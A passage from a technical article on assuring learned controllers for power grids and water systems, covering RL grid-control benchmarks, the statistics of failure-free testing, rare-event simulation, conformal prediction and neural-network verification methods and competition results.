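| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, sudden outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

RL2Grid also has tasks with explicit safety constraints. For these, the researchers used a version of PPO that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and keeps raising the penalty while violations exceed a set threshold. One variant counted unmet demand and split-off areas as violations, and the other counted overloaded lines. Both controlled even the smallest grid poorly and frequently exceeded their thresholds. Their overloads were more severe than those of the agents trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect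 this is because the penalties made it hard for the agents to learn anything useful.

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, divided the grid among several agents and tested them on two years of data. On the 14-substation grid, the best unconstrained team averaged 0.79, a single PPO agent 0.38, and an agent that never acts 0.18. The four constrained versions averaged 0.19, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, so three of them did worse than the agent that never acts.

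The researchers call the constraint satisfaction promising, but there is some reason to doubt this. The overload cost accumulates step by step, so an agent that collapses the grid after a day has little time to overload anything. The version that averaged 0.19 can have completed at most 19 percent of its episodes. The others ended because demand went unmet or the grid split, which are the events its constraint was supposed to prevent. These results cover one family of algorithms with a limited training budget, so they don't rule out constrained training, but they do show that adding a safety term to the training objective does not guarantee safety.

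Scores on the small grid have since improved. RTE organised the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions on the same simulator every year from 2019 to 2023, and the consultancy Artelys topped the last leaderboard (*Artificial agents designed to run a power network*, 2024). *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports an average survival of 98.43 percent with an agent that searches through sequences of switching actions before choosing one, and describes this as effectively solving the 14-substation benchmark. The AI4REALNET research project planned another power-grid contest on Grid2Op for 2026 (*AI Competitions*).

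Comparing scores between papers is risky. An agent that does nothing has no training, so training can't explain why it survived 18 percent of the time in MARL2GRID-TR but 10.5 percent in the tests by Zetto and colleagues, both on 14-substation grids. The scenarios differed, and some were easier.

### What an average leaves out

Nearly all of these results are averages. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports average reward, average steps survived and average decision time for each grid. The 2022 competition score, as described in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), is 0 for an agent no better than doing nothing and 80 for one that completes every episode, with the last 20 points awarded for low energy losses and operating costs. An agent that scores 40 could be mediocre throughout, or excellent on most days and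 very poor on some.

Suppose two controllers are each tested for 100 months of 28 days. Controller A completes 99 months and blacks out the grid in the first minutes of the other. Controller B blacks out the grid every month, 6.7 hours before the end. Both have an average survival of 0.99. A's worst month scores 0 and B's scores 0.99, so anyone comparing worst cases would pick B, even though it causes 100 blackouts and A causes one. The company needs to know the number and size of the blackouts, which neither the average nor the minimum provides.

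Sometimes a paper gives enough to recover part of it. In the tests by Zetto and colleagues, the average episode lost 127 of its 8,064 steps, with a standard deviation of 515 steps between scenarios. For any quantity that can't be negative, the share of cases in which it is above zero is at least

mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²)

which here is 127² / (127² + 515²), or 0.057. So roughly 6 percent of the simulated months, at the very least, ended in a collapse. That is a collapse every 16 months of operation, or 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, more than eight times the loosest SIL limit for continuous operation. The estimate is rough because the published figures are themselves averages over four training runs. They are also averages of each run's peak score, and a real grid doesn't let anyone pick the controller's best week afterwards.

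The simulator may also misrepresent the failures that matter. According to MARL2GRID-TR, Grid2Op omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment. The Iberian cascade took about 27 seconds, less than a tenth of one simulation step. RL2Grid also leaves voltage levels and reactive power out of what the agent observes, and the Iberian blackout was a voltage problem. This simplification is sensible for studying overloaded lines, but we would learn almost nothing from a perfect RL2Grid score about how the agent would handle such a blackout.

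Test scenarios tend to resemble training scenarios as well. Zetto and colleagues held back a tenth of their 1,004 months for evaluation, which guards against rewarding an agent for memorising particular months. But all 1,004 come from the same simulated grid, so the held-back months contain new values but hardly any new kinds of problem. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, deliberately changed the conditions. A plain PPO agent survived an average of 164 of 200 steps in normal operation, but fewer than 50 after a forced line outage. The drop is large, though the samples are small (30 and 20 episodes).

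Finally, the score does not measure how much damage a failure does. A collapse on the last day of a month lowers that month's survival rate by at most 1/28, whether it cuts off one district or the whole grid.

### How much a clean record proves

Counting failures is better than averaging survival, and the most favourable count is zero. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

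P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If λ is large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

A failure rate above 3/T would produce at least one failure in more than 95 percent of tests of length T, so 3/T is the 95 percent confidence limit when a test has no failures. The probability that the true rate is below this limit also depends on which rates were plausible before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/T.

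Grid-control papers count episodes, so the hours tested depend on how long each episode lasts. Malik stops each episode at 200 steps, which is 16.7 hours with Grid2Op's usual five-minute steps. A thousand such episodes without a collapse would add up to about 16,700 hours and put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 / 16,700 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, 18 times the loosest SIL limit of 10⁻⁵. A thousand of RL2Grid's month-long episodes without a collapse would give 672,000 hours, about 40 times as many, and an upper limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which falls inside the SIL 1 band.

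Published tests are often much shorter than either. Malik's best design, which adds a program that overrides unsafe commands, survived the full length of its 20 line-outage episodes. Assuming five-minute steps again, that is 333 hours without a collapse, which puts the upper limit on the collapse rate at 0.009 an hour, or about one every five days.

The lowest failure rates on the SIL scale are impractical to show by testing. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 × 10⁸ hours for 99 percent confidence. Running the controller at 100 sites for a year counts as 100 years of testing only if the sites fail independently.

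### Whether simulation gets around the problem

Two NASA engineers made the general argument in 1993, about software for aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long one would expect to wait for just a single failure:

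| Copies on test | Expected test duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing can still take impractically long when engineers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improving trend. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs had brought one program's failure probability below 0.001 per input. On that trend, reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

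They did allow an exception. If a system receives K inputs per hour, a test of each input takes R seconds and the target rate is λ failures per hour, then

expected test time = R × K / λ

When a system receives few inputs per hour, a fast test can cover many hours of operation in little time. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at 0.1 seconds per test, testing would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 1,900 years for one input a minute, 31.7 years for one an hour and 16 days for one a month. They didn't expect this to help much in practice, because flight control needs at least ten inputs a second, slower systems usually do more computing per input, and somebody also has to check whether each answer was right.

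Infrastructure control looks much closer to the exception than aircraft control does. A grid controller that acts every five minutes receives only 12 inputs an hour, and the simulator checks for a collapse automatically. Computing is also cheap and can run in parallel. The next table still assumes 0.1 seconds per step, a round figure rather than a measured speed of Grid2Op, and requires a test record with no failures at 95 percent confidence.

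| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours | On one real grid | Processor time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 100 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 1,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 10,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 100,000 hours |

The experiments for MARL2GRID-TR took about 120,000 processor-hours. By this arithmetic, a research group could run enough simulations to test a frozen controller down to a rate of 10⁻⁸ simulated failures an hour. An ordinary computer might run the same test for the water tank in minutes, because the tank's level equation is only one line long.

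What such a test limits, though, is the failure rate inside the simulator. The real rate is closer to

real rate = simulated rate + rate of failures from causes the simulator lacks

Suppose the tank simulator draws hourly demands between 0.2 and 0.6 metres, and the controller runs for 3 × 10⁸ simulated hours without a failure. In the real town, a main bursts once in 50 years and raises demand to 0.9 metres. With a worn pump (θ = 0.8) and a starting level of 3 metres, the pump can't keep up even at full power, and the level falls below the 1-metre limit after 14 hours if nobody repairs the main. One burst in 50 years is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the real failure rate is about 230 times the rate that the test seemed to establish. Another million simulated years wouldn't reveal this, because the simulator never draws demands above 0.6 metres.

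Long simulations also need enough weather and demand data. The 1,004 months that Zetto and colleagues used amount to 77 years, and running a frozen, deterministic controller through the same months again adds no information. Anyone who wants 34,000 years of data has to generate them from a statistical model fitted to decades of records at most, so the extremes, which cause the trouble, are mostly extrapolated. Simulation does allow infrastructure controllers to be tested down to very low failure rates, but it is then hard to show that the simulator contains everything that could go wrong at those rates.

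### Making rare failures common

Rare-event simulation reaches low rates with far fewer runs. One version, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions artificially frequent and corrects for it afterwards. If p(w) is the real probability of a scenario w, and q(w) the probability with which the tester draws it, then each failure counts with weight p(w)/q(w):

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × sum of p(w)/q(w) over the runs that fail

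Suppose a grid collapses only when two particular lines fail on the same day, and each line fails independently on one day in 1,000. A collapse then happens on one day in a million, and ordinary simulation needs about 3 million days for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The tester instead raises each line's daily failure probability to 0.5. About a quarter of the simulated days then end in collapse, and each collapse is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability, and 1,000 simulated days are enough to get within about 5 percent of it.

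The gain depends entirely on p(w). If overgrown trees can disable both lines on the same hot afternoon, as happened in Ohio, the real probability of a double outage might be 10⁻⁴, which would make the estimate too low by a factor of 100. The tester also has to guess which conditions are dangerous, because a collapse caused by something that q makes no more frequent will probably never occur in the tests.

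Splitting, another version, does not require such a guess. It divides the path to failure into stages, for instance a highest line loading of 80, 90 and 100 percent, and restarts many copies of the simulation from the runs that reach each stage. If runs have a one in ten chance of passing each of eight stages, the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, and estimating it with 1,000 runs per stage takes 8,000 runs in total. The method only works if the system passes through the stages before it fails, as when a pump slowly overfills a tank. It does not work when a neural network issues one absurd command in a small region of its input space while every line is at 60 percent.

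### Evidence from before the test

Engineers rarely know nothing about a program before they test it. Ladkin and Littlewood name two papers as canonical on judging software by its record, the one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini from the same year. The latter set out the mathematics of drawing conclusions from a failure-free record. In its Bayesian form, a person who starts out with no preference among failure rates should believe, after T clean hours, that the next t hours will also be clean with probability

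T / (T + t)

Ten years of testing without a failure justify even odds that a controller will run without failure for another ten years, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will do so for 100,000 years. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

It might come from evidence that the program has no dangerous fault at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, combine the two kinds of evidence. If p is the probability that the program is free of faults, and θ is its failure probability per use if it is faulty, then

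P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. Their example is an aircraft type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If θ is 10⁻⁷, which is hardly feasible to show, the chance that the whole fleet never has the failure is only 70 percent. With a justified 90 percent belief that the program is fault-free, that chance is at least 90 percent.

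Failure-free testing raises p, the probability that the controller is sound, much more when the possible flaw would cause frequent failures than when it would cause rare ones. Suppose that an engineer gives even odds that a grid controller has a hidden flaw, and then observes 16,700 hours without a failure. If the flaw would cause a failure every 10,000 hours, p rises from 50 to 84 percent. If it would cause one every million hours, p rises only to 50.4 percent. Testing is still useful for ruling out gross defects. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with a guidance fault that was certain to destroy it, and that a single realistic test would have exposed such a fault.

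Bertolino and Strigini consider a high p plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for claims about one specific failure that a formal proof excludes. A float switch is simple enough to qualify, but a network with thousands of weights could qualify only through such a proof. Later work listed by Ladkin and Littlewood adds other evidence. For example, a 2013 paper by Bishop takes account of outside protection and of engineers correcting faults after they appear. However, correcting a fault in a neural network usually means retraining it, which may introduce others.

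### Scenario bounds and conformal prediction

The zero-failure limit assumes that nobody used the test data to design the controller. Scenario bounds allow the designer to use the data. The designer chooses settings so that the controller meets its requirements in N randomly drawn scenarios, and the bound limits the probability ε that it fails in a new one. With a single setting to tune, ε is about 3/N at 95 percent confidence, the same as the zero-failure limit. If the water company runs 1,000 simulated days and sets the high-level alarm at the highest level that occurred, it can be 95 percent confident that the level on a new day from the same source will exceed the alarm with a probability of at most 0.3 percent.

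The bound grows with the number of settings, because more settings let the designer fit the particular scenarios more closely. For ordinary convex problems, where any local optimum is the best one overall, the bound ε is about 4.7/N for two settings and 15.7/N for ten, where N is the number of scenarios. With 1,000 settings and 1,000 scenarios, the bound guarantees nothing. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem and involves many more than 1,000 weights, so the bound is much better suited to a few thresholds around the network than to the network itself.

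Conformal prediction puts an error margin around the forecasts of any program, however complicated. Suppose a program predicts the tank level a day ahead, and the company has 999 past forecasts that played no part in its training. The company takes the tenth largest of their errors as its margin. The next error will be within the margin with a probability of at least 99 percent, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. This holds without a model of the tank or the program, as long as the order of the 1,000 cases carries no information, a condition called exchangeability.

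The smallest error probability that n past cases can support is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing an error probability of 10⁻⁸ requires about 100 million cases. A 99 percent guarantee also holds only on average over all conditions. If 1 percent of days are stormy, the guarantee still holds when the margin is wrong on every stormy day and right on all other days. This is the method's main weakness for a controller that is supposed to keep the water running through storms.

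### When the conditions or the controller change

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, "not merely similar; but identical". They mention software that soon stopped working when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, even though its developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS. Ordinary operating hours would hardly ever include such jamming.

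A less strict rule applies if someone can say how much the conditions have changed. Let c be the largest factor by which any condition has become more frequent. Then the failure probability in a new scenario is at most c times the old one. If stressed days become ten times as common, a limit of 0.3 percent a day becomes 3 percent. The same factor multiplies the error probabilities of scenario bounds and conformal prediction. With importance sampling, a tester who knows the new probabilities can recompute the weights without rerunning the tests. If a condition never occurred in the tests, c is infinite and the rule gives no limit. Freedom from faults doesn't depend on c, because a program that is correct for every possible input stays correct however often each input occurs.

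Updating the controller is a bigger problem, because the test hours then come from a program that no longer runs. A controller that retrains once a week has run for at most 168 hours in its current form, which supports an upper limit of 0.018 failures an hour, or about one every 56 hours. Past forecast errors are also out of date, because a new controller takes the plant into different states. The old controller's fault-free record can't be applied to the new one unless someone shows that the update was harmless.

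An adaptive controller also keeps relevant memory from one trial to the next, which violates a condition that Ladkin and Littlewood place on the mathematics. For programs that restart from time to time, they suggest treating everything between one restart and the next as the input to a single trial. If an adaptive controller never restarts, its whole service life is a single trial, so a real plant provides only one trial.

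A simulator can supply more test hours. If 1,000 simulated ten-year lives, adaptation included, pass without a failure, the chance of a failure in one life is at most 0.3 percent. That is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, 30 times the target of 10⁻⁵. Reaching the target would take 30,000 simulated lives without a failure, which requires a lot of computing but avoids a 34,000-year wait. However, the controller would learn from the simulator in every run, so an error in the simulator would distort the controller's parameters as well as the test.

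## Proving what a trained network will output

The network in a frozen controller is a fixed formula. A program called a verifier can analyse that formula for every input in a region at once, whereas a test checks only the inputs that are tried.

### The question a verifier answers

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the task with a condition P on the network's inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. For a network f, the verifier has to decide whether

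for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets P but whose output breaks Q. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

For the water tank, P could be "the level is between 1 and 3 metres" and Q could be "the command is at most 1", which is full power. Another property is robustness, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If the level sensor is off by up to 0.1 metres, the tank policy's command changes by at most 0.05, because the policy's slope is never steeper than 0.5. Engineers also write properties for particular applications. For example, the networks in ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, advise aircraft on avoiding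 collisions. One of the benchmark's properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

All of these properties concern a single pass through the network, not its repeated use in the closed loop.

### An exact answer

The tank policy has two neurons. Their inputs are z₁ = 2 − 0.5h and z₂ = 1 − 0.5h, and the command is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). For levels h between 1 and 3 metres, z₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first neuron is always active and its output is z₁. But z₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second neuron may or may not be active.

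A mixed-integer programme is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here it represents the undecided neuron with a variable r, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Let z be the neuron's input and y its output, and let a and b be numbers known to enclose z, with a negative and b positive. Four inequalities then make y equal to ReLU(z):

y ≥ z

y ≥ 0

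y ≤ z − a(1 − r)

y ≤ b × r

With r = 1, the first and third inequalities force y to equal z. With r = 0, the second and fourth force y to be 0. Once every r has a value, only linear conditions remain, which computers can solve quickly.

For the second neuron of the tank policy, a is −0.5 and b is 0.5. The solver maximises the command, 2 − 0.5h − y. If r is 1, y is 1 − 0.5h. Since y can't be negative, the level is at most 2 metres, and the command is exactly 1. If r is 0, the level is at least 2 metres and the command is 2 − 0.5h, which falls from 1 at 2 metres to 0.5 at 3 metres. The exact range is therefore 0.5 to 1, and the property holds.

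Each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases. The tank has two cases, but a network with 150 undecided neurons has up to 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Solvers skip most of them by first letting each r take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and the largest command it permits is never below the true maximum. If the relaxed maximum satisfies the property, the solver can discard a whole group of cases. Choosing a and b close to the real limits of z usually helps because the relaxed problem then matches the network more closely. However, no general method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

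### Faster bounds that may be loose

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation of the alternatives, about as much as running the network twice. It carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. In the tank, the first neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting them gives commands from 0 to 1.5. This range is correct but much too wide, because the method does not account for both neurons receiving the same level. A command of 1.5 would need a level of 1 metre at the first neuron and at least 2 metres at the second.

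Linear bound propagation keeps track of that connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For an undecided neuron with input between a and b,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The policy subtracts the second neuron's output, so the lower line for that neuron gives an upper limit on the command:

u ≤ (2 − 0.5h) − α(1 − 0.5h)

Over the region, the right-hand side is largest at h = 1, where it equals 1.5 − 0.5α. The limit is therefore 1.5 with α = 0, no better than before, and 1 with α = 1, which is exact. The upper line gives 1.25 − 0.25h as a lower limit on the command. At 3 metres this is 0.5, which is also exact.

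A large network has one or more such slopes for each undecided neuron. Verifiers search for good values by adjusting the slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit, so if the search stops early, the bound is still correct, though looser. The computation grows polynomially with the size of the network rather than exponentially, and graphics processors (GPUs) can handle many regions in parallel.

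Tuning the slopes isn't always enough. Over the whole safe set, from 1 to 5 metres, both neurons are undecided. The true range of the command is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 1.5, and the best possible lines give −0.125 to 1.125. These lines prove that the command never exceeds 1.2, but not that it never exceeds 1.1, which is also true.

### Splitting the region

Branch and bound resolves cases that the initial bounds leave undecided. The verifier first computes bounds on the network's output over the whole input region and stops if they satisfy the property. If they don't, it splits the region in two and repeats the calculation on each part, until the bounds for every part satisfy the property or one part yields a counterexample.

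If the verifier splits the tank's safe set at 2 metres, both neurons are active in the lower part, and the command there is z₁ − z₂ = 1. In the upper part, the second neuron is off, and the lines bounding the first neuron give a range of 0 to 1. Together, the two parts give the exact range of 0 to 1, even though the policy also bends at 4 metres. In the smaller region from 1 to 3 metres, the same split gives the exact range without tuning α.

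Splitting also makes interval arithmetic precise enough to use, but it takes many pieces. For a piece w metres wide, lying between 1 and 2 metres, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1 + 0.5w. Proving that the command never exceeds 1.01 therefore takes pieces 2 centimetres wide, or 50 of them for that metre. Cutting each of six inputs into 50 pieces would produce about 16 billion boxes.

A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. Splitting inputs works well when the network has only a few of them. With either method, the number of parts can double every round, reaching about a billion after 30 rounds. Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, so the methods differ mainly in how they compute the bounds. A tighter bound takes longer to compute but may make thousands of splits unnecessary.

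### Networks that judge whether a grid is safe

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied the exact method to power systems, to their knowledge for the first time. Their networks classify operating points as safe or unsafe rather than control the grid. Each one takes the planned output of generators, and sometimes loads or voltages, as input. In most of their cases, "safe" means the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one of a list of lines. In the 14-bus case below, it also means that small oscillations die out. An operator could use such a network to screen many plans quickly. On the 14-bus grid, conventional analysis averaged 0.22 seconds per operating point, and the network took 0.00007 seconds.

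For a chosen operating point, the researchers calculated the smallest change in the inputs that makes the network switch its label. They measured the size of this change as ε, the largest shift in any single input as a share of that input's range. The network provably gives the same label for any smaller change. They then compared the results with conventional calculations to distinguish correct switches at the grid's real safety limit from false ones.

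| Grid (buses are connection points) | Inputs | Neurons | Test accuracy | Test points with a false switch within ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 4 | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 buses | 4 | 150 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 162 buses, simplified power flow | 17 | 400 | over 99% | under 1% |
| 162 buses, full power flow | 29 | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

Accuracy alone would have been misleading for the 14-bus grid. Only 15 of its 1,500 test points were safe, so a network that labelled everything unsafe would have been 99 percent accurate.

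The networks in the table have 80 percent of their weights set to zero, which made verification much faster. On the 9-bus grid, the researchers calculated how far the inputs could move from zero generation and load before the label changed from safe to unsafe. This took 473 seconds for a network with all its weights and 2.1 seconds for the reduced one, which was half a percentage point less accurate. Tightening a and b by interval arithmetic cut the time for the reduced network to 1.6 seconds but raised it to 818 for the full one, so tighter limits don't guarantee a faster solution. On the 162-bus grid with simplified power flow, verification of the full network produced no answer within 50 minutes on a laptop, while the reduced one took 22 seconds.

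For the 9-bus system, the region that the reduced network provably classifies as safe was slightly larger than the region that really is safe. The proof correctly described the network's output, but the network misclassified some unsafe points. Similarly, on the larger grid, the nearest point to zero generation that the network classifies as safe was at 65.2 percent, while the nearest one that really is safe was at 66.2 percent. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis consider this reasonably close, but it means that the network classifies at least one unsafe point as safe, despite an accuracy above 99 percent.

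Such findings are useful for repairing a network. When the researchers added 1,152 counterexamples from the training data to the 9-bus training set and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 97.8 to 99.5 percent.

The choice of input region also affects the result. The researchers looked for the most wind power at which the 9-bus network still finds a safe operating point. The true figure is 92.5 percent of the wind farm's capacity, but the reduced network gave 99.1 percent. The solver had set load and other generation to zero, which is impossible on the real grid because the one remaining generator would have to absorb all the wind power. When the researchers required generation to equal load within that generator's limits, the answer fell to 89.0 percent.

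A solver can compare a network's output with the true value only if the true value has a mathematical description the solver can handle. Simplified power flow has one because it is linear. *Closing the Loop* (2022), which studies the stability of a planned North Sea wind power hub, calls complete verification a promising direction for power systems. But it could not give a global worst-case guarantee because the relation between the inputs and the hub's worst-case damping was intractable, even though a physical model was available.

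### Networks that predict power flows

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without breaking the grid's limits. Operators solve it repeatedly, so a network that predicts the solution could save a lot of time. Its prediction may overload a line, however. The quantity to bound is the worst violation over all the loads in a region, which for one line is

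worst violation = maximum over x of (|predicted flow at x| − flow limit)

If the maximum is zero or below, the predictions stay within the limit throughout the region. A positive maximum is the size of the worst overload, which an engineer can compare with the tolerance.

Researchers first applied the mixed-integer method to networks that predict solutions of the simplified, linear problem. Newer verifiers are faster, but they are built for questions in a standard form that leaves out physical equations such as the power balance, which power-system questions usually include. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) shows how to rewrite these questions in the standard form so that a verifier can take the grid's equations into account.

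A newer benchmark covers the full, nonlinear problem. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory built it for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. It tests limits on power balance at each bus, flow on each line, generator output and voltage. One part of the network to be verified predicts the solution, and the other calculates the violations, using sines and cosines among other functions. The inputs are loads near a profile that has a valid solution, and the researchers set the thresholds so that a simple search finds no violation.

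### The 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools from 11 teams in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each question, a tool receives a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers ran all tools on rented computers of equal cost and scaled the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

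α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, came first with 2,344 points in the main track. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and it also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. The α in its name refers to the slopes described above, and β to the technique that feeds the conditions created by each split back into the bounds. The tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent. Vibecheck was second with 2,279 points. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The French tool PyRAT was third with 1,814. In 2025, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had also ranked α,β-CROWN first, among seven tools.

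| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 68 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

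The Lyapunov and certificate questions are steps in proofs that a plant settles or stays safe. For the taxiing controller, the question is whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear controller.

These results are good for control because many learned controllers are no larger than the networks in the first three rows. For a reasonable region and property, a current verifier has a fair chance of finishing. Verification of ACAS Xu has also improved. Its questions originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but in 2026 three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each.

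The power-flow result needs more caution. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 properties, proving 62 and refuting 6, with an average limit of ten minutes per property. But the benchmark varies loads only around known profiles, and the variations don't exactly match physical laws. The size of the variations and the permitted violation were also chosen by checking whether a simple search could break the property. The result therefore doesn't show that these networks respect the grid's limits under every plausible load.

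The competition results also give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. An entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries optimised linear bounds, but never splits. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It proved 17 properties on the power-flow benchmark and none on the safety certificates, where α,β-CROWN proved 62 and 6 respectively. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

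### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

A network's parameter count does not measure how hard its properties are to prove. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties of the Lyapunov network, which has 275 parameters. It settled eight questions about the Lyapunov network, all by finding counterexamples.

The number of neurons that remain undecided in the region matters more. The image questions allow small changes to a particular picture, some of them to a single pixel, so most neurons probably stay in the same state. The Lyapunov questions cover bands that extend through a large part of the state space, where neurons are much more likely to switch. Likewise, extending the tank's region from 3 metres to 5 raises the number of undecided neurons from one to two and makes the best lines inexact.

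A property is also easier to prove when there is a wider margin between the true worst case and the threshold. From 1 to 3 metres, any slope α above 0.4 is enough to prove that the tank's command stays below 1.3, but proving that it never exceeds 1 requires either α exactly 1 or a split. An engineer who can accept a slightly weaker property may get a proof in seconds instead of none.

The Relusplitter benchmark gives the clearest evidence that networks computing the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. It rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons without changing the function, which makes the network harder to verify. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis cut verification time by a factor of more than 200 by using a network with the same layout and nearly the same accuracy. Designing a controller to be easy to verify may therefore be more effective than waiting for faster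 tools.

Every tool still fails on some questions about large regions and hard properties. For one 2026 benchmark, Kaulen selected 60 questions about image classifiers, including many that had taken α,β-CROWN a long time or exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, more than any other entrant.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property as written. A tank controller that always commands 0 satisfies "the command is at most 1", but it would let the town run out of water. To rule out such a controller, whoever writes the specification has to think to add that the pump runs at full power when the level is below 1.5 metres.

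The proof also covers only the stated region. A region that is too small leaves out conditions the plant may meet, and one that is too large includes impossible states, like the zero-load grid full of wind power. Engineers can often set sensible limits for a network that reads a handful of physical quantities, but this is much harder with images or hundreds of sensor channels. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will encounter, so people use small regions around the training examples instead, which leaves the space between the examples uncovered.

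The network also runs inside a larger program. Suppose the tank software divides the level by 5 before passing it to the network, but a technician has configured the sensor to report centimetres instead of metres. At a level of 3 metres, the network then receives 60 instead of 0.6. The proof is still valid for inputs from 0.2 to 1, but the network no longer receives any inputs in that range.

Most proofs also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. An error in the seventh digit is harmless in a pump command, but it can change a grid classifier's answer from "unsafe" to "safe" when the two scores it compares are nearly equal. Rounding also affects verifiers' own calculations. When PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, it rounds so that its bounds still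 enclose the true values.

Even the definition of the network can be vague. Verifiers read networks in an exchange format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues complained that its documentation explains some operations in a single sentence and refers to other software for details. They made a similar complaint about VNN-LIB, the language for stating the properties to be verified. A new version of VNN-LIB with a formal grammar appeared in 2026, and every benchmark in the competition's main track used both versions.

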